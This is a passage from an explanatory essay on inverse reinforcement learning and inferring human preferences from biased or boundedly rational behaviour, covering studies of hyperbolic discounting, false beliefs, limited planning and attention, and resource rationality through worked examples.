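A limit on how much Maria loses takes no account of why she loses it. An observer who knows the kind of mistake she makes, though not its size, can use that knowledge through joint inference. The observer puts one prior on the reward function R and another on the size of the error φ, and updates both on the same behaviour:

P(R, φ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, φ) · P(R) · P(φ)

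Suppose the observer knows that β is 1 and that Maria values the tram ride itself at −1. Punctuality is worth either 0 or 10 to her, with equal probability. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance that she knows the tram's true punctuality record and a 20% chance that she thinks it is no more punctual than the bus. Over a year, she takes the tram on 27% of mornings.

If she cared about punctuality and knew the record, she would have taken it on 73% of mornings, so we can rule out that combination. The other three predict 27%. She may not care and know the record (prior probability 40%), not care and be wrong about it (10%), or care and be wrong about it (10%). The probability that she cares is therefore 10/60, or about 17%. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would have put it at practically zero. Observing more mornings won't raise the probability above 17%, because the remaining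 combinations predict the same choices.

### Temptation, with and without foresight

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, apply joint inference to both false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, so the first step of waiting removes a far larger share of the value than the thirtieth. With *k* = 1 per day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. An ordinary discount factor never causes such a reversal, because each day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value.

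A naive agent plans as if its future self will weigh the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices, including any changes of mind, and plans around them. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch, Alice (not the procrastinator in the earlier simulation) and Beth. Their neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop.

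Suppose the café is worth 10 and a donut 4, with *k* = 1 per step. The nearer donut branch is 4 steps away. The other is 5 steps away, on the direct route to the café, which is 9 steps away. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/10 = 1 and the nearer donut 4/5 = 0.8, so Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café. One step from the second branch, the donut's discounted value is 4/2 = 2 and the café's, still 5 steps away, is 10/6 = 1.67, so she goes in for a donut. Someone who had wanted a donut all along would more likely have gone to the nearer branch.

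Beth has the same values but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in on the direct route and end up with a donut. An 11-step detour avoids the shop, and the café at that distance counts for 10/12 = 0.83. This narrowly beats the nearer donut, so she takes the detour.

An observer can use Alice's route to estimate what a donut is worth to her. If she is naive, *k* is 1 and the café is worth 10, a donut must be worth between 3.33 and 5. If it were worth less, she would have walked past, and if it were worth more, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch. The range is 2.5 to 4.6 with *k* = 3 and 7.33 to 7.37 with *k* = 0.1. With *k* = 0, no value explains her route. One walk is therefore not enough to determine her discounting or the exact value of a donut. But for every positive *k*, the café is worth more to her than a donut, even though she ate one.

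The actual model has more unknowns. Each candidate agent has its own utilities, beliefs about which places are open, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). Evans and colleagues give every component an independent uniform prior over a limited range and check a grid of combinations by computer. They write the agent as a short program that plans by simulating its own future choices. A researcher can add another bias by editing the planning step, without devising a new method of inference.

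Under the model, a route like Alice's implies that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. Beth's detour has another possible explanation if the noodle shop on her way is closed, because she may have been heading there without knowing that. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

The model can also infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. In one test, the same agent has lunch three times, twice at the donut chain and once at the café after a detour like Beth's. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

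### Do people read the behaviour in the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's, ahead of wanting variety or a long walk.

Temptation did less well in the second experiment, which didn't include that background. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. False beliefs and plain preferences did better than time inconsistency, both in their answers and in the model. The invented distances above show why, since temptation produces Alice's route only if the donut's value falls within a fairly narrow range.

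In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. The model's 59% is the probability that the café is the favourite, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of participants. If every participant had thought the café 59% likely to be the favourite, all 50 would have chosen it. The paper's margin of 7 percentage points around the 54% also includes an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence that most people agree with the model.

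All three experiments compare the model's inferences with those of onlookers, but they can't show whether the onlookers are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

### Separating beliefs from rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate a much larger set of false beliefs, namely everything a person thinks about how their actions affect the world. They assume that the person acts almost optimally given these beliefs and that the beliefs stay fixed.

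In the first stage of the method, the person performs tasks with known rewards, and an algorithm looks for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable. In the second, the algorithm keeps those beliefs fixed and uses them to interpret the person's behaviour in a task with an unknown reward.

One known task isn't enough to infer what somebody believes their actions do. If they are trying to reach a single target, the belief that every button leads straight to it explains whatever they press. This explanation fails when there are several targets, because the same button can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some real action would produce, as if they had confused one button with another.

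The same approach works for Maria's false belief. Suppose an experimenter asks her to send parcels by tram or bus and pays her 20 for each one that arrives on time. She doesn't travel with them, so the tram's comfort doesn't matter. If she knew that the tram's punctuality record was 20 points better, the tram would be worth 4 more to her per parcel and she would choose it 98% of the time. Instead she chooses each equally often, which shows that she thinks they are equally punctual. The observer can now rule out that she knows the record, so the probability that she cares about punctuality rises from 17% back to its original 50%. It rises no further because someone who sees no difference in punctuality chooses the same way however much she cares about it.

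Reddy and colleagues simulated a user with scrambled controls on a 7 × 7 grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The algorithm recovered the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of known tasks grew. The restriction to real outcomes helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied by location. In another test, the user steered as if objects had no inertia, and the algorithm recovered exactly that belief.

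Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer rewards from a user with scrambled controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed. The same method found accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs instead. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. They connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The known tasks supply information that the simultaneous method lacks.

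Twelve volunteers played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity, and the algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A software assistant then calculated where each command would have taken the craft in the slower version, and issued the command that came closest to that result in the actual game. Successful landings became significantly more common and crashes significantly rarer (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, players' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

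Reddy and colleagues take the better landings as a sign that they had found the players' real beliefs. But the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped any player, and the study didn't test an assistant that only slowed the craft. Players might also have understood the physics but lacked the time to plan with it. The volunteers tested only the assistant, and Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users.

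The assumption of fixed beliefs suits a player who has practised and still finds the controls awkward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* deals with someone who is still improving. In one of its two models, the agent's choices converge over time to those of a Boltzmann agent with correct values.

### What economists hold fixed

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a branch of statistics that infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews what both fields know about it. With ten states and two actions in each, a policy contains ten independent probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to.

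The probabilities also reveal only differences in value between actions in the same state. Adding 100 to the value of both actions leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Economists make assumptions that let them recover the rewards. The strongest is rational expectations, which means people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists can estimate those probabilities from records of what happened, which removes 200 of the 211 unknowns. They often treat the discount factor as known too, which removes another. For the rewards, they pick an "anchor" action in each state and assume they know its value. In a study of serial-fiction readers, for example, the anchor was to stop reading, with a value of zero. The ten remaining rewards then follow exactly from the ten probabilities.

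The model can fit the observed choices even when any one of these assumptions is false. If the anchor's value is wrong, the model still reproduces those choices perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong too. Assuming rational expectations would rule out Maria's mistake from the start.

Economists can also identify beliefs if they treat the reward as known. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win the game. By setting the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can infer from a player's choice of serve how he thinks each direction affects his chances. Reddy and colleagues also treat the reward as known when they use known tasks. Observers can identify the discount factor along with the rewards if they watch experts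 who plan over different horizons.

Rawat and Rust cite proofs that certain forecasts about behaviour under new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. An economist who only wants one of those forecasts doesn't have to work out which reward function is true.

### Known goals and unseen circumstances

An agent can be unpredictable in environments it has not experienced, even if its reward is known and its beliefs about everything it has experienced are accurate. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) for AI systems that maximise a visible measure of success. They assume that the system has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

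In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is in the healthy range for 40% of patients. Under treatment A, half of those patients recover, and under B all of them do. In a second scenario, everyone also takes a drug that puts their blood pressure in the healthy range. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. The system may therefore estimate that B would cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its estimate of B's advantage could lie between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

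Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after a change like this. This condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Theorem 3 shows that the observer can't rule out any decision if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how.

The system's beliefs about what would have happened in different circumstances are even harder to infer. For example, it may believe that its decisions are fair in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Theorem 5 implies that every possible record of behaviour is compatible with a system that believes this.

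Allowing for small errors widens the range. If the medical system's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any event), the estimated advantage of B can be anywhere from −55 to +88 points. For someone like Maria, the parcel experiment can therefore reveal what she believes about trams but may reveal nothing about what she expects from a new ferry.

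### Mistakes that reveal the reward

Maria's false belief hides how much she values punctuality. But Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that other errors made the reward easier to infer in simulations where the observer knew exactly how the agent erred.

Their clearest case is a driver who wants to move into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the observer learns almost nothing about it from the manoeuvre. Myopic drivers, who plan only three or five steps ahead, also merge between the cars if they care little about speed. If they care enough about it, they try to overtake the front car and go off the road, and the observer can infer from this mistake that speed matters a lot to them.

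Chan and colleagues score the inference by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who considers four weights equally likely has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver lowers the loss only to 1.383. Watching the five-step driver lowers it to 0.824, and watching the three-step driver lowers it to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true weight instead of 25%. A second method of inference showed the same pattern, though Chan and colleagues started its search from the true weights, which made the inference easier.

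In general, good decisions conceal the reward when many reward functions have the same best action. Mutual information measures how much the policy reveals:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

Here θ is the reward parameter, H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about it before seeing the policy π, and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty afterwards. Chan and colleagues prove that the reduction in uncertainty, H(θ) − H(θ | π), can be zero for a flawless agent and as large as possible for a Boltzmann agent. For example, if one action is worth a positive whole number θ and the other is worth 0, a flawless agent always takes the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ.

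The proof assumes that the observer knows β and the exact probabilities. In practice, different values of θ may give probabilities that are too close to distinguish. With β = 1, the agent picks the worse action about 4.5 times in 100,000 if θ is 10 and about 1.7 times in 100,000 if θ is 11. An observer would need a very long record of behaviour to tell which value is correct.

To find out how common the effect is, Chan and colleagues altered different parts of the Bellman equation. A flawless planner uses this equation to value each state by the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discounting produces myopia. They tested the resulting agents in 20 random decision processes with 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps, every bias except one improved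 the inference at some strength, compared with flawless behaviour. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses, based on prospect theory.

This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse. Still, the result suggests that the ideal person to learn from may be someone who makes mistakes.

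### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

The benefit depends on modelling the error correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated every agent as a Boltzmann agent, inference worsened by far more than it had differed between correctly modelled biases. In some cases it was worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. This can happen because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the observer's probability for the truth falls from 25% to 1%, the log loss rises from 1.39 to 4.61.

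One of their examples is an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a nearby reward at the bottom and another further away at the top. If the agent plans no more than four steps ahead, it takes the bottom reward without considering the top one. An observer who models the agent as Boltzmann-rational assumes that the agent compared the two, and infers that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one.

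An approximate model of the bias was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, observers who knew the type of error but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even observers who confused two kinds of myopia, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results are averages over simulated agents, so they are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no error in the discount factor is safe in the worst case. An observer still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased agent than from a flawless one.

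Chan and colleagues used no human subjects, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the inferred one against it. They suggest that people could learn to act myopically on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot. This might work in a driving simulator, but it could be dangerous on a road.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Joint inference gives a probability of zero to any explanation outside the modeller's list, however much behaviour is observed. Evans and colleagues at first assumed that the two donut branches were identical, which ruled out the possibility that Alice liked the second branch better. In the second experiment they allowed the branches to differ, and this explanation did better than temptation. A longer list makes such omissions less likely, but every extra bias adds unknowns and gives the observer another way to explain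 the same behaviour.

The modeller also decides which items on the list are errors. Rawat and Rust point out that economists and computer scientists arrived at nearly the same formula for choice probabilities but interpret it differently. Ramachandran and Amir treat Maria's occasional bus rides when she knows the timetable as mistakes. In the economists' model she never makes a mistake, because on those mornings something the observer can't see, such as a friend on the bus, makes the bus the better choice. The two models predict exactly the same frequencies for a single decision.

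Hyperbolic discounting can also be treated as either a planning error or part of the reward. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted value of each meal as what Alice wants, and treat the discounting as a flaw in her planning. Someone else could include the discounting in the reward function and say that she wants a donut more when it is one step away. Both versions predict the same choices, but an assistant built on the first would try to keep her out of the donut shop.

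Beth's detour looks like better evidence of a bias, because she walks two extra steps to avoid the donut and so seems to regard it as a temptation herself. Yet one step from the door, she would choose the donut. Evans and colleagues treat her preference when planning the route as her true one, rather than her preference at the door. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but Evans and colleagues made it when they wrote the model, before observing any of Beth's behaviour.

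## What does it help to assume that the agent plans with limited computation?

An observer can model the limits that cause many different mistakes, such as limits on search, memory and attention, instead of listing biases one by one. For example, the single assumption that a chess player looks three moves ahead predicts that the player will fall into traps that take five moves to close and avoid those that take two. The Boltzmann model can't make this distinction, because it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how much value the agent loses by it, and not on how hard the mistake is to see.

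### Why easy decisions are better evidence

A commenter on an online forum gives an example. Someone is offered a direct choice about whether to shoot their own foot off, and declines. They are then asked whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and will lose the foot if they answer wrongly. They answer wrongly. An observer who assumes unlimited reasoning power will conclude that people want to lose a foot when the choice is presented as a maths question.

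Suppose that people who can work out which action serves their goal take it 99% of the time, and that the observer starts with even odds on whether this person wants to keep the foot or lose it. When the person declines the direct offer, the odds rise to 99 to 1 in favour of keeping it. If the observer assumes the person has unlimited computation, a wrong answer about the digit counts as choosing to lose the foot. This is equally strong evidence in the other direction and brings the odds back to even. A desire to lose the foot only during maths questions would explain both choices. Even if the observer initially considers this desire 1,000 times less likely than a plain wish to keep the foot, two wrong answers make it about ten times more likely than that wish.

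Now suppose the observer assumes that the person can't calculate the digit and has to guess. The guess is wrong half the time whatever the person wants, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many digits they get wrong. The guesses don't have to be random. Someone who always says "even" makes a systematic error, but it doesn't change the odds because they would say "even" whatever they wanted.

Most decisions fall between these extremes. Let *c* be the probability that the person can work out the answer. They pick the option that serves their goal with probability 0.99*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*). If *c* is 1, each choice changes the odds by a factor of 99. If *c* is 0.5, the factor is 2.9, and if *c* is 0.1, it is 1.2. The observer therefore learns what people want mainly from their easy decisions and uses this to interpret the hard ones, assuming that people want the same things in both.

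The observer also has to know which decisions are hard for people. The commenter proposes modelling a person as AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that uses the best program it can find within fixed limits on length and running time. The commenter admits that AIXI-tl's mistakes probably differ from human ones. Another participant agreed that people are cognitively bounded agents of some kind, and said the question was how to model them.

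### Inferring goals from paths through a maze

Cognitive scientists had already tested a simpler model of the planner against human judgement. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other by inverse planning, which means inferring which goals and beliefs would lead a model planner to the observed actions. In their experiments the agent's beliefs are always correct, so only its goal is unknown. The model planner tends to take short routes, with Boltzmann noise in its choice of actions. The mathematics is close to Bayesian IRL, but Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether human observers reason this way.

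Participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall, which in some mazes had a gap. If the dot went round the wall when the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, participants thought B less likely, as inverse planning implies. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four routes by one agent and predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between participants' judgements and the predictions of four models.

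| What the model assumes about the agent | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal, in hindsight (16 people) | Future route (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have one stop to make before its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

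The correlations are high, but no single model does well at all three tasks. In the first experiment, the rule that uses only the last movement does almost as well as the best planner, and a few paths account for most of the differences between the models.

All the planning models also assume the agent has worked out the best route to every goal. They can explain a detour as noise, and some can explain it as a change of mind or an errand, but none can represent an agent that hasn't planned far enough ahead.

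### Planning a little at a time

Small children seem able to infer someone's goal even when the plan fails. In an experiment described in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an 18-month-old watches a man bang a stack of books against a closed cabinet, then walks over and opens the doors for him. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm with a similar ability, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

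One of their test environments is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. A short-sighted agent may spend its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without seeing that it needs to collect two other keys first. It can then never reach the gem.

The model agent first draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations its search will explore before it moves. With the main settings, the average budget is 38, and very small or very large budgets are rare. The agent scores each situation by the steps needed to get there plus a rough estimate of the distance still to go. In the maze, this estimate ignores walls and doors, which is one reason the agent ends up in dead ends. The agent usually explores the situation with the best score next. If two scores differ by 1, it picks the better one about 22,000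 times as often as the other at the main noise setting, and about seven times as often at a higher noise setting. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. It also replans if something unexpected happens.

SIPS runs this model for many hypotheses side by side. Each hypothesis, called a particle, combines a possible goal with a partial plan. The main tests used ten particles per goal. After every observed step, the algorithm does three things:

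1. It extends any particle's plan that has run out, using the same limited search as the model agent.
2. It compares the particle's prediction with what the agent did and adjusts the particle's weight.
3. If a few particles have most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weakest ones.

An optional step can bring back a goal that the algorithm dropped too early, or revise a plan from the point where its prediction went wrong.

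Older methods calculate the best action for every goal in every situation before they can interpret any of the agent's steps. SIPS avoids this because "you don't need to think further ahead than they [the agents] do", as Vikash Mansinghka, one of its designers, puts it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL. One sampled situations at random. The other received the observed paths in advance, which would be impossible in live use, so it could focus on the situations that mattered. The percentages below show how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and the times are averages per step.

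| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gem maze, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the three larger tasks, SIPS was between 15 and 180 times faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But these results mostly reflect how much computation each method needs. Ordinary Bayesian IRL scored no better than chance in two tasks because its calculations had not converged. The version of Bayesian IRL that was given the paths in advance ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every task, even though the flawed paths came from the agent model that SIPS assumes. SIPS did have an early advantage in the gem maze, where it was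 right 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44%.

A pilot study provides better evidence that SIPS handles mistakes well. Eight people watched ten paths through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the better-informed Bayesian IRL. On one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. The participants and SIPS then switched their guess about its goal to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow one, because Boltzmann noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps.

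Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people doing the tasks themselves. SIPS picked out the true goal in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in the spelling task. This tests SIPS against people's actual goals as well as onlookers' judgments, though it had to choose from just three or five goals. It also shows that the assumed planner doesn't have to be exactly right. But when simulated agents in the spelling task used a much cruder estimate of distance than SIPS assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such agents behave so randomly that any observer would find their goals hard to infer.

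### Mistaken goals and slips of the hand

A person may also plan sensibly for the wrong goal, or fail to carry out a good plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added both possibilities to the same agent model. In the spelling task, the agent may temporarily replace its goal word with a scrambled version. In both of the paper's tasks, it may also do something it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

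Different kinds of mistake produce different behaviour. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house has probably made a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop first, they probably planned badly.

In one example, the agent wanted to spell "pear" but stacked the blocks as "paer". Participants identified "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In the gem maze, participants knew which gem the agent wanted as soon as it opened the first door on the way, even though they could see that it would now never reach that gem. A flawless planner wouldn't make this move if it wanted that gem, so the Boltzmann model raised the probability of the only gem that was still reachable without a key.

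Across 16 paths in each task, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling task (27 people), higher than that of any simpler model. But when the only mistakes were slips, models without limited planning matched people slightly better than the full model did. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes in the spelling task, probably because the agents corrected them within a move or two, which made the mistakes look like noise.

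Alanqary and colleagues fitted the model's settings to the judgements they were trying to explain, although the results held over a wide range of settings. They also designed the paths to contain these particular mistakes. The experiments therefore show that people allow for such mistakes, but they don't show that the list of mistakes is complete. People can apparently allow for a mistake without knowing what went wrong. When asked about paths with a mistake, 81% of participants noticed one in the gem maze and 70% in the spelling task, but they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time.

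### Inferring how much somebody thinks

SIPS assumes a distribution of search budgets. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead estimates each agent's budget along with its rewards. In the paper's example, an agent goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to reach. When the maze makes the orange star harder to find, but no further away, the agent goes to the blue one. The rewards and distances are the same, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour both times. Both choices make sense if the agent can look only a few steps ahead. We can infer the agent's preference from its choice in the easy maze, then use its choice in the hard maze to estimate how far it can search.

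Trying every possible budget would normally be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. A single run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones, so trying them adds little computation.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits of different value. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. They conclude that the remaining prediction errors probably come entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. This is discouraging for anyone who mainly wants the rewards, because the method estimated them less well than the budgets even though the data came from exactly the kind of agent it assumes.

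The method also matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on records of people playing chess and describing colours to each other. The budgets it inferred correlated with the players' skill. But nearly all chess players want to win, so predicting their moves mostly tests the model of their planning.

Assuming a single computation limit for each person may also be too simple, because people think harder about some decisions than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) presents a method that lets planning depth vary between situations. It cites earlier work on large-scale route prediction in which a planner that looked ten steps ahead did at least as well as one with no limit. Lowering the discount factor isn't a substitute for shortening the search, because it gives distant rewards less weight but still assumes that the agent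 considers all of them.

Another way to learn about the limits on an agent's planning is to choose environments in which its behaviour reveals most about them, as in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). Villin and colleagues choose environments in a similar way, but to learn the reward.

### Limited attention

A driver can plan perfectly well and still crash because they didn't take the ice into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first decides which objects to think about and then plans as if nothing else were there. Each set of objects C has a score:

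score(C) = reward from acting on that simplified picture − number of objects in C + bias

The driver chooses a set by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The bias represents habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice automatically, while a driver from southern California may not.

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice would improve a driver's expected reward by 8. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves an advantage of 7, and an unbiased driver notices the ice 99.9% of the time. A bias of −10 lowers the advantage to −3, and the driver notices the ice only about 5% of the time. If noticing it were worth 30, the same driver would almost always notice it. The model therefore predicts that people overlook things mostly when the stakes are low, unless the bias is very strong.

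The driving task is a small grid. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it 40% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not those about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that almost every driver pays attention to parked cars, which leaves little evidence of the underlying bias.

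They then ran a standard IRL method, which assumes that drivers see everything, on 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. To explain why the car kept driving over ice, the method could add a reward for driving on ice, assume noisier choices or change the discount factor. Even the best combination fitted poorly. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

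When the fit is poor, the observer can at least see that something is wrong with the model. But the error was visible here only because the method had so few rewards to adjust. With a separate reward for every action in every situation, it could have matched the driving much more closely by attributing detailed preferences about ice to the driver.

In a more realistic simulator, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They could recover the biases of 215 drivers, all simulated, from about 12 minutes of driving each. The method was given these drivers' values, so it can measure inattention when the values are known. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to future work.

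### Are biases the best use of limited resources?

The models so far assume particular limits on search or attention. Resource rationality is the broader claim that people use their limited time, memory and attention about as well as they can. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts, because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend using resource rationality to unify what psychologists know about biases and to constrain models of human decisions. They argue that a list of biases is only as good as current psychology. Learning the biases from behaviour instead runs into the sign-flip problem. Resource rationality could help with that problem because finding the worst meal on a menu takes as much effort as finding the best, so Omar would save no effort by reliably choosing the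 food he dislikes.

Under this assumption, an observer can even learn about an agent's values from what she neglects to check. Suppose Maria thinks the tram is probably no more punctual than the bus, but sees a 5% chance that it has improved and now runs on time on 90% of mornings. She has 200 more commutes ahead of her. If punctuality is worth 10 to her, she would gain 1 per morning by switching to an improved tram, so checking its record has an expected value of 0.05 × 200 × 1 = 10. If punctuality is worth only 6, the gain is 0.2 per morning and checking is worth 2. Suppose the observer knows that avoiding the time and trouble of checking is worth 5 to her. If she never checks, the observer can infer that punctuality is worth less than 7.5 to her.

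If the observer doesn't know the cost of checking, the inference fails. Maria might care a lot about punctuality but find checking so tedious that it costs her 15. An observer who assumes a high enough cost of thinking can explain almost any mistake as resource-rational. Rawat and Rust describe an approach from economics that uses people's choices to estimate both their rewards and their cost of acquiring information. For Maria, the observer would need to see whether she checks when more or less is at stake.

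Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory recast many biases as optimal and help an observer work out which planners to expect, but they object that this would be extremely difficult in practice. The biases may be optimal only in the environments of our ancestors, and the approach would have to assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". For example, an ancestor who rarely found anything sweet did well to eat it on sight. An observer who treats Omar's taste for cake as a good solution to that scarcity will conclude that he wants to store energy and have more descendants, though he may want neither.

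Defenders of resource rationality can reply that a model of limited planning doesn't have to explain where goals come from. SIPS works for any goal on its list, and looking a few steps ahead is useful whether somebody wants children or a blue gem. Evolution could have produced a general-purpose planner that people now use for goals of their own. People also develop shortcuts during their lives while pursuing those goals, as the driver in North Dakota does. This reply works well for models of search and attention, where the limits are similar whatever the person wants. The reply is weaker for appetites and fears, because evolution may have shaped the goal and the shortcut together.

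Omar's cake is a difficult case for this approach. Choosing between a salad and a cake on the same counter takes hardly any planning, so an observer who assumes only that Omar's computation is limited will take his choice as strong evidence that he wants the cake. To count it as a mistake, the observer could treat self-control as another limited resource, but would then have to decide how much of it Omar has.

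## Is it enough to assume that the agent is roughly competent?

An observer who has no theory of Omar's self-control could make a weaker assumption, that people mostly get what they want, by whatever means. This requires no list of biases or model of how people think. It can be stated as a limit on regret, where Omar's policy earns at most *e* less than the best policy, as measured by his true rewards.

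### What a limit on regret rules out

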